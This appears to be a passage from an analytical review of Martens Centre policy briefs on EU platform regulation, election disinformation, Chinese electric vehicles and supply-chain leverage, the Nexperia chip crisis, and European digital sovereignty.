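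### Election disinformation

In June 2024, the month of the European elections, the Centre published a brief that seems to conflict with these calls for lighter regulation. Romănishyn (2024), in *Enhancing Election Integrity by Strengthening EU Defences Against Disinformation*, called for "rigorous regulation" of online media and platforms. Alexander Romănishyn is a former deputy economy minister of Ukraine, and Lilkov edited the brief.

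Like Czarnocki, Romănishyn starts from the way platforms profit from attention, but he gives figures for how well falsehoods attract it. He cites research that Twitter users were 70% more likely to retweet false news than accurate news, and that falsehoods on Facebook got six times as much engagement as factual posts. He then goes through criticisms of the DSA and of the voluntary code on disinformation that accompanies it, and finds seven gaps:

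- The DSA does not define disinformation, so member states may apply it differently.
- Its main duties in this area fall on the very largest platforms, while services such as Telegram and Discord get less scrutiny.
- Regulators, fact-checkers and companies need more money and staff.
- Most big platforms have not kept their promises to work with fact-checkers.
- The Commission may have too much power over political speech.
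- Enforcement varies between countries, and is especially hard where politicians spread the falsehoods themselves, as in Slovakia's 2023 election.
- Transparency rules may do little about algorithms that amplify sensational content.

The list is useful, but Romănishyn doesn't sort out the conflicts in it. Some critics want the DSA to cover more services, while others fear that it already encourages platforms to delete legitimate speech, as a similar German law reportedly did. He also writes as though disinformation were a type of illegal content that platforms must remove. Most false political claims are legal, and the DSA deals with them mainly by requiring the largest platforms to reduce risks. A missing definition isn't necessarily a defect either. *The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation* argues that EU law has enriched the idea of democracy without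 defining disinformation.

His recommendations are surprisingly mild after the call for rigorous regulation, since none of them would regulate a platform. He compares fourteen options and picks five: summits, partnerships with companies, public awareness campaigns, training for officials, and open-source AI that detects disinformation. In his scoring table, summits help to close six of the seven gaps, though a summit cannot write a definition into law or make Telegram comply with it. He chose the five partly for speed, but even the quickest would take a few months, and voting began on 6 June.

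He also omits the election guidelines that the Commission had issued under the DSA earlier that year. According to EUbusiness, the Commission uses them to ask the largest platforms to review their own measures after a vote and publish the results. Later elections, including Germany's snap election of February 2025, were a better test of the law. Democracy Reporting International studied the German election and described how the Commission used open cases against platforms, the disinformation code and a rapid response system. In another report, it identified access to publicly available data and platforms' responses to reported content as early problems with the DSA. Better enforcement could fix both without a new law.

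### Can stricter platform rules go with fewer rules?

The strongest argument that the 7Ds and Romănishyn's proposals are compatible is that they mostly concern different companies. A start-up that sells accounting software in 27 countries has little power over anyone and gains a lot from simpler rules, while a social network with 100 million users can affect an election. Regulating the start-up lightly and the network strictly fits the social market economy and the way the DSA already works. Romănishyn's complaint about uneven national enforcement is also close to Kaklauskaitė's about the single market, since both want one European rule in place of many national versions. His five measures would add no legal duties for small companies.

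This works well for enforcing the DSA as it stands, but less well for extending it. Calabrese and Müller, in *Election year 2024 and tech policy around the world*, also list direct messaging among the areas where elections have brought new problems, so Romănishyn has a point about Telegram. But a law that covered every messaging service would also cover the young European competitors that the 7Ds programme is meant to help. A narrower rule, triggered by a service's reach during an election campaign, would do them less damage.

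Lilkov's own plans for the DSA are harder to reconcile with deepening rather than widening. He would add common security standards for software and apps, and let the Commission flag an app as "malign" or in breach of European standards. He defends these stronger EU powers as a practical necessity, and an app that spies on its users probably does so in more than one country. But a flag could ruin a company, and his proposal includes no standard of proof or right of appeal.

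## Technology competition with China and European digital sovereignty

Lilkov treated foreign technology as a security problem well before the 7Ds. His *Made in China: Tackling Digital Authoritarianism*, written for the Martens Centre in early 2020, describes how the Chinese state uses technology to watch and censor its citizens. One example is the Social Credit System, which draws on data from different government sources and can punish and publicly shame individuals. Lilkov also describes a "techno-nationalism" in which Beijing subsidises its technology giants, shields them from foreign competition and pushes them into markets abroad.

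Lilkov warned that other countries were importing this model, and he wanted the EU to protect its citizens from abuses of facial recognition and AI. The Centre's recent papers on China deal much more with factories and supply chains, and they cover surveillance mainly in connection with cars.

### Electric cars and the National Intelligence Law

Goodman (2025) argued in *China's Electric Vehicle Challenge to Europe* that Chinese electric vehicles threaten European jobs and data. Sam Goodman is policy director of the China Strategic Risks Institute and a former adviser to Britain's Labour Party, an unusual background for a Martens Centre author.

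A modern car's sensors, navigation and entertainment system collect data, which a small cellular module sends to the manufacturer's cloud. Goodman says Chinese carmakers keep those servers in China. The country's National Intelligence Law requires them to work with the Ministry of State Security and forbids them to tell foreign partners or governments how far they do so. He argues that European regulators could therefore never find out what a carmaker shares, and that inspecting the car wouldn't be enough because the maker can send it new software at any time.

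China has reasoned similarly about American cars. Some Chinese cities, military sites and government buildings barred Teslas, and regulators lifted the ban in April 2024 only after Tesla agreed to use software from the Chinese company Baidu.

Goodman shows that Beijing has the legal power and the technical means, but he cites no case of a Chinese carmaker giving European drivers' data to the ministry. All the carmaker data scandals he lists involve non-Chinese brands. Volkswagen, for example, had a breach affecting 3.3 million people, and Tesla employees shared videos that customers' cars had recorded at home. The lack of a known Chinese case is not very reassuring if the law forbids disclosure, but by that reasoning no Chinese company could ever clear itself.

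Goodman's main remedy would require all EVs in the EU, whatever their brand, to store their data in a "sovereign cloud" developed by the EU and to use cellular modules from European suppliers. Approved providers would store the data until the cloud was ready. Local storage solves only part of the problem, because the intelligence law binds the company wherever its servers are. Beijing could still order a carmaker to hand over any data its engineers can read from Shenzhen. The cloud would have to limit the manufacturer's access, and Goodman doesn't explain how that would work with remote repairs and updates. He also gives no cost for the cloud or the modules, although Chinese companies had 63% of the world market for the modules in 2022.

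Goodman would automatically ban foreign EV operators that break the GDPR by sending data out of the single market. The ban would cover Tesla as well as BYD, the largest Chinese EV maker. This is far harsher than current practice. Irish regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion for illegally transferring Europeans' data to the United States, but it stayed in business.

### A cap on Chinese cars

The EU raised tariffs on Chinese EVs in October 2024, and Goodman thinks this may have slowed their growth in the EU market. Chinese brands averaged 8.3% of the EU's EV market that year, against a forecast of 11%. He has little faith in a minimum price as an alternative. The EU agreed on one with China for solar panels in 2013 and dropped it in 2018, and China now supplies 95% of the panels Europe uses.

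Goodman therefore proposes capping Chinese producers at less than 10% of the EV market. He cites as a precedent the limits Japanese and Korean carmakers once accepted on their exports to Europe. He doesn't mention that World Trade Organization rules have since banned such "voluntary" restraints.

The cap also counts cars by brand rather than by where they are made, so it would restrict a BYD built in Hungary but not a Tesla shipped from Shanghai. This distinction is becoming more important. Transport & Environment's *UK government leaves carmakers vulnerable as Chinese competition intensifies* puts cars made in China at 17% of the EU's battery-car sales, down from 22% in 2024. Meanwhile, Chinese brands' share of all car sales in Europe's five largest markets rose by 3.3 percentage points in three months, according to Rhodium Group's *Don't Stop Me Now*. Goodman's own 2026 figure for the Chinese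 share of the EU's EV market is around 11%, so his cap would now force Chinese sales down.

A cap would hurt European buyers by removing cheap cars from the market before European carmakers could replace them. Bruegel's *A smart European strategy for electric vehicle investment from China* (2025) notes that these carmakers can't yet supply affordable EVs at scale because their production costs are high and they lack batteries.

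Goodman proposes addressing the battery shortage through joint ventures with Japanese and South Korean manufacturers, which had nearly a quarter of the world market in 2024. He expects them to share technology more readily than Chinese companies would. One Chinese company, for example, cancelled a planned battery plant after Sweden set strict conditions for it. This is the most practical of his three main proposals, though the Japanese and South Korean market share has been shrinking for years. The proposal is hard to reconcile with his idea of giving Chinese carmakers a deadline to transfer technology or face a ban. He believes Chinese law makes such transfers nearly impossible, so the deadline would amount to a delayed ban.

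### Where China still needs Europe

In *Made in China, Powered by Europe*, which the Martens Centre (2026) launched in May, Goodman (2026) asked which Chinese industries still depend on European suppliers. Goodman wants the EU to use these dependencies as leverage in negotiations, as China does with rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

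Goodman's best evidence comes from semiconductors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits on advanced chips, and it sells over 90% of the most capable machines of the previous generation. Goodman cites a Reuters report that Huawei has copied an extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers and second-hand parts, and aims to make chips with it by 2028. But ASML is already banned from selling its most advanced machines to China, so Europe can't threaten to cut them off. It could only offer to lift the ban or tighten the limits on older machines, and the United States would have strong views on both.

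In civil aviation, over a quarter of the suppliers for the C919, China's rival to the Airbus A320neo, come from the EU. France's Safran makes the engines with General Electric, and Germany's Liebherr supplies the landing gear. The supplier list dates from 2020, but Goodman also cites research showing that China made slow progress in replacing foreign suppliers between 2020 and 2024, with no change in materials and components.

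Aviation also provides his only real test of the strategy. In May 2025 the United States suspended General Electric's licences to export engines for the C919, then restored them over a month later, allegedly in return for rare earths. Goodman wants the EU to restrict aircraft parts too, and to have its aviation safety agency refuse to consider approving the C919 for at least ten years. The second idea is a mistake, because airlines and foreign governments trust the agency to judge whether aircraft are safe, and an order to stall a competitor would give them reason to doubt its other decisions. China could also retaliate by buying fewer Airbuses, and Goodman doesn't estimate what that would cost.

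The case for **pharmaceuticals and biotechnology** is much weaker. Goodman says EU companies dominate vaccines, citing the 51% of the world market held by Merck, Sanofi and GSK, but GSK is British and the Merck that makes vaccines is American. He also reports that Italy, Germany and France together received twice as many pharmaceutical patents as China in 2024, but he uses figures for European patents, which favours companies filing at home. He also cites a 2025 outbreak of the chikungunya virus in Guangdong, when only one French and one Danish company made a vaccine. He doesn't show that China bought any. Withholding medicine would also be hard to defend, and China dominates the supply of active ingredients for generic drugs.

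Japanese and European companies supplied 90% of the high-end ball screws that China bought in 2022 for robotic arms and legs. Several of the suppliers Goodman names, including ABB and Maxon, are Swiss, so the EU doesn't control their exports. The leading Chinese makers of humanoid robots either buy locally or don't disclose their suppliers. Goodman doesn't know how much these companies depend on Europe, so he sensibly asks the Commission to investigate.

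### Use it or lose it

Goodman concludes that China's need for European suppliers is shrinking every month and will probably be gone within ten years. He offers no model and no separate forecasts by sector, though his evidence suggests that the need is shrinking much faster in some sectors than in others. Foreign robot makers' market share fell from 70% to 53% in three years, while the supply chain of the C919 airliner barely changed in four. China might therefore stop needing European robot makers in less than ten years but still need European aircraft engines after that.

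Acting soon because of the deadline could also bring the deadline forward. A Chinese company that loses its European supplier has a strong reason to fund a domestic one, and the threat of losing one may have the same effect. Goodman partly allows for this by reserving leverage for specific situations, such as a trade war or a Chinese invasion or embargo of Taiwan.

China has already shown how it might respond. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earths, originally in response to American tariffs, and several European companies had to halt production. Others gave the Chinese commerce ministry confidential details of their supply chains to get licences. Goodman thinks mutual dependence can restrain Beijing, and says South Korean companies faced no restrictions because their country's supply chains are so closely linked with China's. He admits that his evidence for this is anecdotal.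 Even if he is right, Europe would have to withstand a shortage of magnets for longer than China could do without aircraft parts.

The member states are also divided. Spain's prime minister spoke out against the EV tariffs, and Spain abstained in the vote. When China later imposed duties of up to 19.8% on European pork, Spanish producers paid about 9% and Iberian ham was exempt. China can also single out countries for punishment. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G network in 2020, and the following year the Swedish company Ericsson's revenue in China fell 46%, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on*.

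Goodman replies that the EU stayed united during Brexit, when the Commission negotiated for all member states and a €5.4 billion fund helped the countries that lost most. But Britain, unlike China, had no factories to offer governments that broke ranks. The fund is the more useful part of the comparison, yet his recommendations include no equivalent for companies hit by Chinese retaliation. He wants governments to agree in advance to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's law for answering economic blackmail, if China restricts rare earth exports further.

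### Nexperia and the ten-cent diode

The case of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, showed how dependence can harm Europe. In *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner*, Ferenczy, Fang and Tozzi (2026) used the case to argue for closer industrial ties with Taiwan. Ferenczy is a visiting fellow at the Centre, and her two co-authors work at a think tank in Taipei. One of their sources is an unnamed executive at a Taiwanese chipmaker that could gain from their proposals.

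The crisis began on 29 September 2025, when the United States announced that it would extend its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a rarely invoked emergency law to take control of major decisions at the company. Ferenczy and her co-authors say this blocked a plan to move European research and equipment to China. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports, citing the court record, that the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had resisted changes that could have shielded the company from the American rules.

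On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain products without a licence. The company did nearly 80% of its assembly and testing in Dongguan, China, so carmakers soon ran short of parts.

Most of these parts are cheap and technically simple. Each does a single electrical job, such as switching a current or protecting a circuit. Engineers usually call a chip "legacy" or "mature" if it is made with a process of 28 nanometres or larger, and many of Nexperia's components use processes well above 90 nanometres. Nexperia makes over 110 billion components a year, about a tenth of the world market for this type. An electric car may contain up to 3,000 semiconductor devices of all kinds. A missing ten-cent diode can stop production of a €60,000 car because a carmaker usually needs 12 to 24 months to approve a new supplier.

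Ferenczy and colleagues blame European companies as well as Beijing. Infineon and STMicroelectronics moved into more profitable chips, and carmakers bought the cheap ones without worrying about who owned the supplier. Chin (2025) points out in *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* that governments made a similar error by concentrating on advanced chips and assuming that older ones mattered little.

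The dispute has since nearly split Nexperia, although the Dutch intervention may have kept technology in Europe. In February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation of the company. On 11 November it confirmed that the officials it had appointed to oversee Nexperia could look for new investors, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported. The officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, which are in effect separate from the rest. Wingtech calls the officials' plans expropriation. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reported that the Chinese side had resumed work in Dongguan, while the Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

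### The case for Taiwan

Ferenczy and her co-authors want a formal EU–Taiwan "Semiconductor Resilience Partnership" that covers older chips as well as the advanced ones Taiwan is known for. Taiwanese companies helped European carmakers through the pandemic chip shortage, and some already had the necessary approvals, but their customers went back to Chinese suppliers when Chinese chips became cheaper again. To get priority in the next crisis, carmakers would have to sign multi-year contracts and share the risk of unsold stock.

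That means paying more for chips in ordinary years in return for protection against shortages. The European Investment Bank would help cover the cost of approving second suppliers, but the paper doesn't estimate how much the higher chip prices would add to the price of a car. The paper also proposes that the Commission keep a watch list of critical technology companies and be able to impose conditions on foreign owners after a takeover. With these powers, the Commission might have caught the problems at Nexperia earlier.

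Their advice on European factories is less clear. They ask for dedicated funding and binding capacity targets for older chips by 2030, then warn that subsidised plants could become "stranded assets" because Europe has expensive energy and too few specialist suppliers. Buying from Taiwan avoids that waste, but they don't discuss the obvious danger that a Chinese blockade could cut off Taiwanese and Chinese chips at the same time. Taiwan makes sense as one of several suppliers, and the Dutch side of Nexperia is already looking further south.

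### What about American technology?

The Centre's authors recognise Europe's dependence on American companies, but they don't treat it as the same kind of problem as dependence on China. Lilkov came closest to doing so in 2020, in *Europe and the Digital Cold War*, which lists both Chinese digital authoritarianism and Silicon Valley's "unrestrained data monopolies" as threats. He feared a future in which America supplied the software, China the hardware and Europe only the data. He also complained that the American technology lobby was filling Brussels debates with clichés, although the Centre's own sponsors probably include American technology companies.

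He wanted Europe to reduce its dependence on China and the United States by becoming stronger in networks, cloud computing, AI and cybersecurity, with much more joint funding, because he thought regulation alone would fail. He still distinguished between the two countries, describing China as an authoritarian state that exports its methods and the American model as an unregulated "Wild West".

Goodman notes that the United States and China both dominate cloud computing and that European providers have lost ground at home. But he applies his argument about intelligence laws only to China. American law also lets the authorities demand data from American cloud companies, even when it is stored in Europe. America's independent courts and free press are a good reason to worry less, but Goodman doesn't make that comparison. He saw Washington's cutoff of engines for the C919 as a tactic for Europe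 to copy, though it could equally be a warning to any European company that relies on American chips or cloud services. In his 2026 paper, he uses American AI chips mainly to measure how far behind China is.

The Centre's authors have become warier of Washington as a political partner. In September 2024 a Martens Centre (2024) brief urged the EU to deepen transatlantic cooperation against a shared challenge from China. In 2026 Ferenczy wrote of "a less-reliable America" in a Martens Centre brief on South-East Asia. Goodman, in his 2026 paper, gives Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada as examples of trusted partners. He wants the Industrial Accelerator Act, a planned EU law on strategic industries, to favour goods from Europe or partners like these.

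### Who should own the alternative?

Goodman's plan for cars would go further than the EU's 2026 technology sovereignty package in one respect, because it would require every EV maker to use a particular kind of storage. The security rules for buying cloud services that ECDPM expected in the package would instead influence what buyers choose. Such rules are cheaper to try and easier to reverse. They also affect American companies more directly, because those companies dominate the cloud market, whereas Goodman's proposals are designed with China in mind.

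In a 2026 brief, the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), the centre-left's counterpart to the Martens Centre, favours public digital infrastructure. On this view, sovereignty depends on public control of essential digital services as well as on where the supplier comes from. Most of the Martens Centre's proposals would instead strengthen private European companies or find them safer partners. A European cloud company could fit these proposals and still leave a hospital dependent on a single private supplier. Public ownership would solve that problem, but it could leave the hospital with a worse service and no other supplier.

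Goodman's sovereign cloud falls somewhere between the two. He wants the EU to develop it and carmakers to use it, which sounds a lot like public infrastructure, but he doesn't say who would own, run or pay for it.
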